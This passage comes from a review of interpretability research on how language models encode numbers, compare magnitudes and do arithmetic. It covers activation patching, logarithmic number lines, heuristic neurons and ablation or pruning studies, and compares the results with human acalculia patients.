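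Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix's nine-value approximation of the activation for the right number. On addition problems, this raised the score of the right answer 86 percent as much as inserting the complete activation did. For multiplying by 1.5, the figure was 66 percent, while a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions reached 85 percent. Multiplication therefore seems to use information that the helix leaves out, which matters for attempts to damage a model's knowledge of the times table.

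Later work found these codes in many more models. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from three families and found that all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. Probes built from waves also recovered numbers from text about recipes, dates and medical codes, usually with more than 90 percent accuracy.

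### A compressed number line

On a logarithmic number line, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 100 and 200 are as far apart as 10 and 20. The numbers 68 and 73 are log₁₀(73/68) ≈ 0.03 apart, while 1 and 6, which also differ by five, are 0.78 apart, about 25 times as far. A system that compared numbers by their positions on this line would have much more trouble telling 68 from 73 than 1 from 6. Similarly, people take longer to pick the larger of two numbers when the numbers are close.

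AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for this kind of compression in six models. They reduced the activations for numbers of very different sizes to positions on a line and measured how much the gaps grew from one power of ten to the next. The gaps would grow tenfold on a linear scale and stay the same (a factor of 1) on a logarithmic one. The estimated factors were between 0.54 and 1.33, close to logarithmic, although in one model the numbers were badly out of order. But when the researchers chose the line that best predicted the numbers, the factors ranged from 1.15 to almost 15, so the apparent spacing depends heavily on the choice of line.

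*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between complete activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A logarithmic scale fitted these distances better than a linear one in every layer of the upper half of both models. Size on the logarithmic scale accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distance, while the number of digits accounted for only 8 to 15 percent. Cacioli argues that earlier studies seemed to disagree because a smooth curve looks straight over a short range, so a probe that assumes even spacing can still recover numbers fairly well.

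This is good evidence for a compressed number line but weak evidence against the other codes. Of the study's 17 multi-digit numbers, every one except the number 15 ends in zero, so the study could hardly have detected a code for the units digit.

### Neurons for numerical patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at single neurons instead of directions. Their main example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

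About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these neurons to one of the patterns they had defined. They conclude that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than following a general procedure or memorizing every answer. For each of the four operations, roughly 45 percent of the important neurons mattered only for that operation. An ablation could therefore impair multiplication more than subtraction even if neither depended on recall or on magnitude. McCloskey's group made a similar argument about patients.

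The pattern neurons and the helix may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J with waves from the helix, and combinations of these waves can make a neuron respond to even numbers or to a range of results.

### Different codes for different tasks

A model can hold several of these codes at once, and their directions shift with the task. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, placed the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order and other properties. In Qwen2.5-Math, a model with extra training on mathematics, the direction for magnitude and the direction separating odd from even numbers were 88.8° apart. Two random directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so the two codes are about as independent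 as unrelated ones. Projecting out magnitude should therefore leave the odd–even direction almost unchanged.

The direction separating prime from composite numbers was only 68.8° from the magnitude direction. Since cos²(68.8°) ≈ 0.13, projecting out magnitude would also remove about 13 percent of the prime-composite direction's squared length. A model might then get worse at recognizing primes without any separate damage to what it has learned about them.

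The activations for different tasks also lay largely in different subspaces. The main directions for one task usually captured less than 20 percent of the variation in another. Yet after a linear transformation, most pairs of tasks matched closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. The arrangement of numbers seems to stay the same across tasks but lie along different directions. Removing the magnitude directions found with comparison sentences might therefore leave most of the magnitude information used in other tasks intact. Hu and colleagues did not test this, because they measured activations without changing them.

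### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open models on questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Probes identified the larger number from the models' activations more than 90 percent of the time. The models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time, and guessing would have scored 50. The gap was among the widest in Llama 2 7B, where the probe scored 98 percent and the model's own answers scored 51.

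Cacioli found the same gap in Mistral with ordinary digits. The model had a clear logarithmic number line, but it scored 50 percent on questions like "Which is larger, 47 or 83?" because its choice depended on the order of the options. In Llama, adjusting the number line affected comparison least in the layer where the line was clearest.

Interventions are therefore better evidence than probes about what to ablate. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched for the directions that control a model's answers. They studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts text and images, as it added and subtracted numbers below 100. For example, when the model was about to answer 31, they replaced its activation along the chosen directions with the values from a problem whose answer was 52. The replacement counted as a success only if the model then wrote 52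 in full. With 22 of 3,840 directions, it succeeded 69.3 to 86.2 percent of the time, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was given as text or as an image.

Juan and colleagues then asked how much of this control came from the repeating codes. In Gemma, the 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23 percent of the full effect on text problems. The other 11 recovered about 7 percent, so most of the effect required both groups together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 most wave-like directions recovered 84 percent. Both models had visible waves, but the waves were close to sufficient only in Llama. A lesion designed from the Llama results could therefore miss much of what Gemma uses.

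The same study found that nine of Gemma's 22 directions largely determine the next digit, while the other 13 carry information about the whole number. For example, if the answer is 52 and the experimenter replaces only the values along those 13 directions with values from 57, the model still writes 5, but in 77.6 percent of such cases it then ranks 7 above every other digit. Damage to the nine directions could therefore make a model write wrong answers while it still represented the right number, much as ATH often said a wrong number when she knew the right one.

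### Is the number line the model's sense of magnitude?

The number line and the slow waves are the best candidates for representing magnitude, because both encode a number's approximate size. But a model may not need either to choose the larger of two numerals. It could compare the hundreds digits, then the tens if those are equal, then the units. This procedure gives 73 as larger than 68 because 7 is larger than 6, without representing how big either number is.

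Levy and Geva tested comparison with pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. Llama 3 8B had these accuracies:

| Digit that differs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Units | 94% |
| Tens | 97% |
| Hundreds | 92% |

Pairs that differ in the hundreds are at least 100 apart, while pairs that differ in the units are at most 9 apart. If the model had relied on a blurred sense of size, it should have done best on the hundreds, but it did worst. This result fits a model that compares digits better than one that compares magnitudes. Other models and prompts leave fewer errors to analyse, since Yuchi and colleagues report that the models they tested compared numbers in the same notation with 100 percent accuracy.

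Language models may also compare numbers in a third way. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes neurons that compare two numbers only within particular ranges, and later neurons that combine these results into a single direction for the answer. Removing that direction could impair comparison while leaving the representations of both numbers' sizes intact.

A model that still picks 73 over 68 after an ablation may have kept its magnitude code, or it may be comparing digits. MAR's comparison scores were similarly ambiguous because he could have relied on the order of the numbers. Cacioli's questions about whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight" are a better test because the model cannot answer them by comparing digits.

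### Where would an arithmetic fact be?

The pattern neurons come closest to stored facts because each links certain inputs to certain answers, but each neuron helps with many problems. For example, a model could have one neuron for even results, another for results between 50 and 60, and a third for multiples of 7. Only 56 fits all three patterns, so together the neurons could answer 7 × 8 although none of them stores that fact. Removing the third neuron would weaken the whole seven times table, and removing the second would also affect sums such as 30 + 25.

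Language models may even use magnitude to compute exact products. Juan and colleagues found that, in Gemma's middle layers, probes could detect a product's approximate size before they could reliably identify the product itself. If later layers use that estimate, removing magnitude would also harm multiplication, which the triple-code model does not predict for people. But only 100 of the 1,000 multiplications in their test had two single-digit numbers, so the finding may not apply to products like 7 × 8, which the model could recall directly even if it works out 47 × 8 in stages.

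## What is lost when a model's arithmetic components are removed?

Researchers have removed much of a language model's ability to do arithmetic while leaving most of its other abilities intact. In the clearest case, the damaged model reasons correctly through a word problem but gets the last sum wrong, much as some patients forget arithmetic facts but still know what to calculate. The experiments do not show that the models lost stored facts, and the researchers did not test whether the models could still judge magnitude.

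### Ranking weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop a model from reciting passages of its training data, not to damage its arithmetic. They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public, so they could check what it had memorized.

The method relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A direction in the weights has high curvature if a small change along it makes the loss rise steeply, and is flat if the loss hardly changes.

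The curvature is high for a single memorized item because a small change to the right weights is enough to spoil an exact recitation. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) mentions a proposal to find mislabelled training data by using the curvature for individual examples, since a network can fit mislabelled data only by memorizing it.

Averaging over many texts reverses the order. Each memorized item depends on its own directions, while nearly every text depends on the directions for shared skills such as grammar. If a shared direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorized quotation and 0 for the other 999 texts, their averages are 1 and 0.1. The direction that matters most for the quotation is therefore flatter on average, and memorized items end up at the low end of the ranking.

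Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature with an approximation from 2015 called K-FAC. They applied it to the weight matrices in the MLPs, each of which turns an incoming vector into an outgoing one. The procedure has four steps:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. At each weight matrix W, they recorded the incoming activations, a, and the gradients, g, which measure how the loss would change if the matrix's output changed.
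2. They averaged the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ over the text and found the main directions of each average. Every incoming direction vⱼ has a strength μⱼ, and every outgoing direction uᵢ has a strength λᵢ.
3. They rewrote W as a sum of simple components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. Each component reads one incoming direction and writes one outgoing direction, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set all the others to zero.

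A few components can account for that 60 percent. Suppose the strengths are 4 and 1 on one side and 3 and 1 on the other. Multiplying each strength on one side by each on the other gives 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first product is 60 percent of the total, so the edit would remove the other three.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of a 32-layer model and left the attention heads unchanged. They chose these settings by searching for the ones that best suppressed memorized passages without doing too much general harm. Because they did not choose the edit for its effect on arithmetic, the arithmetic deficit is not just the most lopsided result picked from many trials.

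A test on image classifiers supports the claim that low-curvature components are responsible for memorization. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier on images of which 10 percent had random labels, so it could learn those labels only by memorizing them. Removing the low-curvature components reduced the share of these images that the classifier gave their memorized labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The share it labeled correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 percent, and it also got better at classifying new images.

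### What survived the edit

Merullo and colleagues report the edited language model's scores as shares of its original ones:

| Ability | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions about facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The last row shows how often the model, given the start of a memorized passage, continued it word for word. Before the edit, it almost always did.

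The range for mathematics covers only some of the tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model's score fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent, or 66 percent of the original. On a multi-step arithmetic test, it fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent, or 40 percent of the original. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, it fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent. Most of those questions have ten options, so guessing scores about 10 percent. The model's score above chance therefore fell by more than half. Its score on computer science questions from the same exam stayed at 26 percent.

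Difficulty alone does not explain this pattern. Before the edit, the model did about as poorly at working out the order of seven objects from clues as at multi-step arithmetic. Yet its ordering score fell only from 32.8 to 30.4 percent. Its score on evaluating expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

General damage to language does not explain the loss of arithmetic either. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with Balanced Subnet, an existing method that learns which weights to switch off to suppress memorized passages. Both edits made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, Balanced Subnet slightly more so. Yet after Balanced Subnet, the model still scored 61.0 percent on GSM8K and 27.2 percent on multi-step arithmetic. Balanced Subnet also targets memorization, so it is not a random-lesion control, but the comparison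 shows that an edit can do similar general harm while harming arithmetic much less.

### The sheep problem

The deficit can be narrow, as one word problem shows. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston, and the model has to find the total. The model wrote the same reasoning before and after the edit. It calculated that Charleston has 4 × 20 = 80 sheep and Toulouse has 2 × 80 = 160, then set up the total as 20 + 80 + 160. The intact model answered 260, while the edited model answered 220.

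The edited model set up the calculation correctly, and its total was roughly the right size. Similarly, the physician DRC could still explain what the four operations do and often knew an answer roughly but not exactly.

The resemblance is weaker in which step failed. ATH and BRI had lost many multiplication facts but could still add, whereas the edited model got both products right and failed at the addition. Few people know the sum of 20, 80 and 160 by heart, so in a person this error would look like a slip in calculation, not a forgotten fact. This is also only one example, and Merullo and colleagues note that the edited model's answers do not always follow the original model's so closely.

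The abilities the model kept also differ from those ATH and BRI kept. ATH and BRI could still judge magnitude, but Merullo and colleagues report no test of whether the model could choose the larger number, estimate, or place numbers on a line. Their logic and reading tests mostly measure other abilities.

Two of their tasks are close to tests of magnitude, but neither isolates it. In one, the model counts the objects of a certain kind in a list. The curvature edit lowered its score from 62.4 to 39.6 percent. Balanced Subnet lowered it almost as much, to 45.6 percent, so the loss of counting is less specific to the curvature edit than the loss of arithmetic. In the other, the model answers questions about a table of penguins' ages, heights and weights. The curvature edit lowered its score from 51.4 to 48.6 percent, but only some of the questions require comparing numbers.

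### Had the model memorized its sums?

Merullo and colleagues give two possible explanations for the loss of arithmetic and do not choose between them. The model may have memorized the answers to many problems, or exact calculation may need precise directions that the model uses for little else. In either case, the directions involved would be flat on average, because the ranking reflects only how widely the model uses a direction.

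A language model might have memorized sums such as 47 + 38, which hardly anyone knows by heart. One of the mathematics tests consists of additions and subtractions with two-digit numbers. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of such numbers, and a model with 7 billion parameters has ample room to store all their sums.

The results for other facts further complicate the comparison with patients. Merullo and colleagues ordered types of fact roughly by how often they occur in text. Accuracy changed by only a few points on the most common types, such as the largest city of a country, but fell by as much as 78 percent on the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company.

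If arithmetic facts behave the same way, the most familiar ones should survive the edit because so many texts contain them. The model could store 3 × 3 = 9 as a fact and still keep it, while losing rarer ones. BOO, however, had trouble with facts as familiar as 3 × 3. The curvature edit may therefore have spared the facts whose loss defines the human deficit. Breaking down the scores by how often each problem appears in text would test this, but the published results do not include that breakdown.

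### Removing heuristic neurons

Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to patterns in arithmetic problems. When they set to zero all the neurons that respond to one type of pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent. The average loss was smaller on problems that did not fit.

One missing type does limited damage because several types support each answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports similar redundancy in six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts where the group produced this behavior, the other five neurons could make up for the loss of any one. Removing all six changed most predictions substantially. A model can therefore still perform a task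 after losing neurons it normally relies on.

Nikankin and colleagues did more damage by choosing neurons separately for each problem, removing those that responded best to the patterns the problem fitted. In Pythia 6.9B, another open model, removing 25 such neurons from each middle and late layer brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less harm. This is a strict control because those neurons also contribute to arithmetic.

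The result identifies the neurons behind a given answer, but the lesion was different for each problem, while BOO had the same damage whether she was multiplying or comparing numbers. The study's fixed lesions are therefore a better comparison, and they caused the smaller loss of 29 points. All these tests used arithmetic problems, so they do not show how much the ablations harmed performance on other tasks.

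The team also repeated the problem-by-problem ablation on earlier versions of Pythia, saved during training. If the model had first memorized answers and learned the patterns later, removing these neurons should have hurt accuracy less in the early versions, but accuracy again fell close to zero. However, the earliest version the team tested could already do arithmetic well, so the model may still have memorized answers before that point.

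Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, used a fixed lesion for each arithmetic operation. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three formats. Replacing these neurons' values with averages quickly reduced the right answer's score relative to the model's top choice. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect. For the ablations, the study reports this relative score rather than the share of correct answers, and it too tested only arithmetic.

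Naganna and colleagues also found that a model may fail at a problem in one format and solve it in another. Llama 3 8B got 97 percent of multiplications right as code but only 75 percent as symbols. Similarly, ATH could write some answers that she could not say. The researchers copied the shared neurons' values from a successful run on code into a failed run on symbols. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons' values corrected almost none.

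They conclude that the failed runs used the right neurons in the wrong state, but the repair is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A probe can usually read the answer from this model's residual stream by layer 19, and the copied values included some from later layers. Copying them may have supplied the answer, in which case we would learn little about whether the model could have found it from the symbols.

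### Pruning the weights for mathematics

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) tested what else their lesion harmed. They scored each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the size of the input it receives, once for 500 mathematical word problems and once for 500 questions about reading comprehension or general knowledge. They then zeroed the weights that scored highest for mathematics, except those that also scored highly for the other questions.

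Christ and colleagues pruned the weights that were important for math but not for other tasks. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model they tested, this removed only 1.5 to 1.8 percent of all weights but destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. They found the same in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Scores for reading comprehension and general knowledge fell about as much as when they pruned the same number of random weights. When they also pruned the weights that math shares with other tasks, the pruning ruined the other abilities as well.

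They also amplified the selected weights, multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model. This raised GSM8K scores by 4 to 17 percent. Since amplifying the weights improves mathematical performance and pruning them harms it, it is less likely that pruning merely broke something all mathematical answers pass through.

A sample answer suggests that the pruned model had lost more than arithmetic. In one word problem, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The intact model correctly answered that she needs $5 more. After one version of the pruning, the model kept repeating that her parents and grandparents had given her $15, and it never reached a calculation.

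The edited OLMo model got as far as the last sum in the sheep problem, but this model lost track of the problem itself. In Berger's terms, its failure looks more like secondary acalculia than primary. A score on word problems can't show whether a model has lost arithmetic or the ability to organize a solution, so this one might still have completed "7 × 8 =" correctly. The location of the weights also suggests a broad loss, because they were spread fairly evenly through the layers, whereas the neurons that produce answers to bare arithmetic problems lie mostly in the middle and later ones.

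### Recall or calculation?

None of these ablations separates recalled facts from calculation, partly because the tests contain few problems that a person would answer from memory. Naganna and colleagues drew from 2,520 possible multiplications, of which at most 100, or 4 percent, were products of two single digits. Word problems mix familiar products with longer sums, and each problem is scored as a whole, so the scores do not show which kind of step failed.

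Testing recall with multiplication and calculation with subtraction, as researchers do with patients, would be risky in a language model. Nikankin and colleagues found that six attention heads were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3 8B's performance on addition, subtraction or division, but that multiplication needed 20. If multiplication were mostly recall, we would expect it to need fewer heads than the other operations, because simple recall should need only the two numbers and the operation. However, most of the multiplications involved at least one number above 9, and the times table alone might need fewer heads.

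More direct evidence suggests that familiar and unfamiliar products depend on some of the same neurons. Shilov and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million pieces of text, without choosing arithmetic tasks in advance. They grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions, then removed each group to see which predictions changed. One group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 supported multiplication and division, including "2*8=", factorizing 799 and converting kilometres to miles. Without these neurons, the model completed "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47.

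Most adults can recall 2 × 8 from memory but have to work out 17 × 47. Removing a single group of 42 neurons disturbed the model's answers to both, which suggests that it doesn't use separate sets of neurons for recall and calculation. But Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token before the answer. The model could retrieve 2 × 8 and calculate 17 × 47 separately at an earlier stage, then use the same 42 neurons to turn either result into an answer. Their method also puts each neuron in only one group at a time, which can hide smaller groups within a larger one.

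Small sums also seem to share a mechanism with larger ones. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although with only twelve months it could have memorized the answers. When the researchers patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about other months, the model tended to answer "February".

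The addition was traced to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP. The same neurons contribute to questions about months, weekdays and hours and to sums of numbers up to 100. A person might recall the answer to 6 + 8 but calculate 68 + 27, while this model appears to use one mechanism for both. That makes it harder to find an ablation that removes the small sums and leaves the larger ones intact.

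The model can also calculate correctly and still give a wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues took questions about months that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and patched its activations from those questions into an addition problem. In 63 percent of these tests, the model then gave the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month, so its wrong answer was not evidence of a lost fact or a failed calculation.

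*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) comes closest to the required test. It divides the multiplication of a long number by a single digit into steps, including the product of two single digits, and measures how removing each attention head affects individual steps. This resembles the distinction between a patient who has forgotten 7 × 8 and one who can no longer carry. But the single-digit product is part of a longer calculation, and attention heads mainly move information between tokens, so a head that matters for 7 × 8 may only be retrieving the 7 and the 8.

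## What changes when magnitude features are removed or steered?

Altering the features that carry a number's size can make a language model name 12 as the larger of 12 and 61. In one small model, erasing them reduced number comparison to chance. These experiments target the same kind of loss that MAR and LEC suffered, but they test only half of the patients' pattern. None of the researchers who disturbed comparison also tested the altered model on 7 × 8 or any other arithmetic, so the results don't show whether its arithmetic facts survived.

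### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, looked for the circuit behind a simple comparison, meaning the small set of attention heads and MLPs responsible for most of the model's performance on it. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. GPT-2 small scored 81.7 percent, on a scale from −100 (only invalid years predicted) to 100 (only valid years predicted).

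To find the circuit, they fed one component at a time the values it would have received if the war had begun in 1701. If the component matters for the comparison, this change raises the scores of end years that are too early for a war that began in 1732. Seven of the 144 attention heads and the last four MLPs stood out. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the scores of later years. No single neuron they examined did the comparison, but the ten most important neurons in one MLP together roughly did.

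When this circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the model received the 1701 version, the score was still 72.7 percent. With the inputs swapped, the score was −36.6 percent, meaning GPT-2 mostly predicted years that were too early.

Erasing the information about size did much less harm. Inside the circuit, the activations for different start years lie in order, like a number line. Removing the dimensions that showed this order hardly changed the score. Hanna and colleagues also erased everything a linear probe could use to read the year from the heads' outputs, which lowered the score only to 64.7 percent. Either GPT-2 doesn't depend much on the ordered layout, or its MLPs can read the year in a way a linear probe can't.

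Hanna and colleagues point out that the circuit's MLPs could have memorized which years follow each start year. If so, damaging them would be more like removing stored facts than removing a sense of magnitude. GPT-2 does use the circuit beyond dates, for instance to complete a price range, but it also uses it where it shouldn't. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicts a later year.

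One result hints that exact answers depend on other parts of the model. GPT-2 relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs for prompts such as "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", which should continue with 05. This is weak evidence for a separate arithmetic system because GPT-2 did not settle on the exact answer. The researchers also did not damage the greater-than circuit and then test the model on these sequences or on sums.

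*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, later examined the same task using features from a second network that imitates GPT-2's MLPs. Some features raised the scores of large years almost regardless of the start year. Another contributed only for start years from 6 to 14, where it favoured answers from about 10 to 30. Goodfire selected the features using a single sentence about a war that began in 1711, so there may be many similar features for other ranges. It measured what each feature adds to the scores but did not remove any, so the results don't show which features GPT-2 needs for comparison or arithmetic.

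### Do other models compare numbers in the same way?

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" The models had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and each answered at least 98 percent correctly. The researchers then swapped the two numbers and copied activations from one version of the question into the other. In every model, changing the activations at the numbers' first digits affected the answer.

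In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 mattered most. Copying the output of one restored 37 percent of the difference between the two versions, and copying the other restored 20 percent. The next strongest head restored only 7 percent. A plot of the two main dimensions of the residual stream separated "yes" questions from "no" questions only after this layer. The other Qwen models showed a similar pattern. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the answer was already visible before the layers with the strongest heads, which suggests that those heads pass the answer on rather than produce it.

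Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models concentrate comparison in a few heads, while Gemma and Llama spread it across many. The evidence is good for Gemma, whose two strongest heads scored 8 and 7 percent. It is weaker for Llama, whose top two scored 23 and 9 percent, a sharper contrast than the 22 and 13 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Still, removing one head would probably impair comparison more in some models than in others, so we can infer little about Qwen from an ablation that fails in Gemma.

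The researchers also steered the Qwen heads by finding the main direction along which a head's output varies and adding multiples of it to that output. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" shifted roughly in proportion, and its answer often flipped. This direction encodes the yes-or-no answer rather than the size of either number, so a model could answer wrongly after steering and still represent both numbers correctly. The experiments did not test arithmetic, which would have helped to show whether steering had disturbed the model's representations of the numbers.

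### From two numbers to one answer

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* follows a comparison in more detail, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers asked the model to complete sentences like "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". They describe four steps:

1. At the first number's last token, the activations for different numbers lie along a curve, a simple case of what mathematicians call a manifold. Despite the curve, a number's position along one straight direction in layer 13 gives its size.
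2. An attention head in layer 14 copies this size to the second number's last token.
3. At that token, the two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Each pair of numbers is therefore a point in a plane, and a line through the plane divides the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.
4. Neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a verdict on which position holds the larger number.

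To test the direction in layer 13, the researchers ran the model on pairs such as 99 and 61, then on 12 and 61. They changed the activation for 12 only along that direction, giving it the value for 99. The model then answered that the maximum of 12 and 61 is 12. The change had this effect in 94 percent of 400 test cases. Because the model wrote 12 and not 99, the change must have affected which number counted as larger but not which digits to write. A stroke is unlikely to disturb magnitude this selectively.

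The model may not normally rely on this direction. The researchers found it by training it to change the answer, and they acknowledge that such a search can find shortcuts the model does not ordinarily use. When they replaced the entire activation at the same place, the model gave the intended first digit only 7 percent of the time. If only the direction mattered there, replacing the entire activation should have worked about as well as replacing the direction alone. The later steps support the account better, since changing a pair's position in the plane worked 81 percent of the time when the first number differed and 94 percent when the second did.

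The researchers then identified 12 comparator neurons among the 37,888 in layers 14 and 15, six in each layer. When they changed the position in the plane again but froze these neurons at the values they had without the change, the intervention was much less effective. Much of the plane's influence on the answer therefore passes through these 12 neurons.

Freezing the neurons only stops them from responding to a change; it doesn't destroy them. A stroke tests whether a part of the brain is necessary for an ability, while changing an activation tests whether a part of the model is sufficient to alter the answer. The researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero, but they claim only that the neurons are sufficient, since the model might still compare numbers by another route.

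The test pairs were also easy. The numbers were more than 10 apart and had different first digits, so the tens digit alone was enough to choose the larger. The same interventions might work less well on pairs such as 68 and 69, where a model has to use the units digit.

The researchers did not test arithmetic after any of these interventions, but they suggest that addition may depend on more of the curved structure than comparison does. If so, erasing the straight direction could harm comparison and largely spare addition, a pattern like MAR's.

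### A clear number line that does little

The Qwen researchers searched for a direction that changes the model's answer. Cacioli instead looked for the direction that best predicts a number's size on a logarithmic scale, then tested whether the model uses it.

The planned version of the experiment used comparisons between numbers written as digits and found little effect. Llama 3 8B got 97.6 percent of them right, which left almost no room to detect one. Cacioli repeated the experiment with questions such as whether "three dozen" is more than "twenty-eight", on which Llama scored 78.6 percent. Altering the activation along the magnitude direction in layer 5 shifted the probability of the model's choice by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.07 times the shift from random directions (about 0.7 points). Larger changes along the magnitude direction had larger effects.

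In layer 23, where the number line was clearest, intervening on the magnitude direction had only 1.22 times the effect of intervening on a random one. An experimenter who chose the layer with the clearest number line to ablate would therefore have picked one where this intervention had almost no specific effect. The contrast between layers was smaller in Mistral 7B, where the ratio was 2.85 in an early layer and 2.29 in the layer with the clearest number line.

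Cacioli gives two reasons for caution. First, the direction came from only 26 numbers, while each activation has 4,096 dimensions, so in any layer some direction fits the numbers perfectly and others would fit just as well. Second, the experiment tested whether one direction was sufficient to shift the answer, not whether the model needed it. Later layers might use magnitude nonlinearly or spread it over several directions, and the experiment would not have detected either.

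The effect in layer 5 is also small, so it is better evidence of where the model uses magnitude than of how severely damage there would impair it. Cacioli tested rough arithmetic by asking the unaltered models whether 47% of 89 is more than 38% of 112, but did not repeat the test after changing the magnitude direction.

### Numbers with units

Words like "dozen" stop a model from simply comparing digits, but they also require it to combine a number with a unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, using questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

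The correct answer depends on the sum of two differences. On a logarithmic scale with base 10, the numbers differ by

log(110) − log(1.2) ≈ 1.96

and the units by

log(0.01) − log(1) = −2

The sum is negative (−0.04), so 1.2 m is slightly larger. A model could get this right by converting both lengths to metres, or by treating the larger number and the larger unit as separate hints and weighing them against each other.

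The seven Qwen and Olmo models behaved more as if they were combining separate cues from the number and the unit. They did well when one quantity was much larger and worst when the differences in number and unit nearly cancelled. For near ties between metric lengths, where the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller, the true difference in size explained only 2 percent of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preference. Which side had the larger number and which had the larger unit together explained 76 percent.

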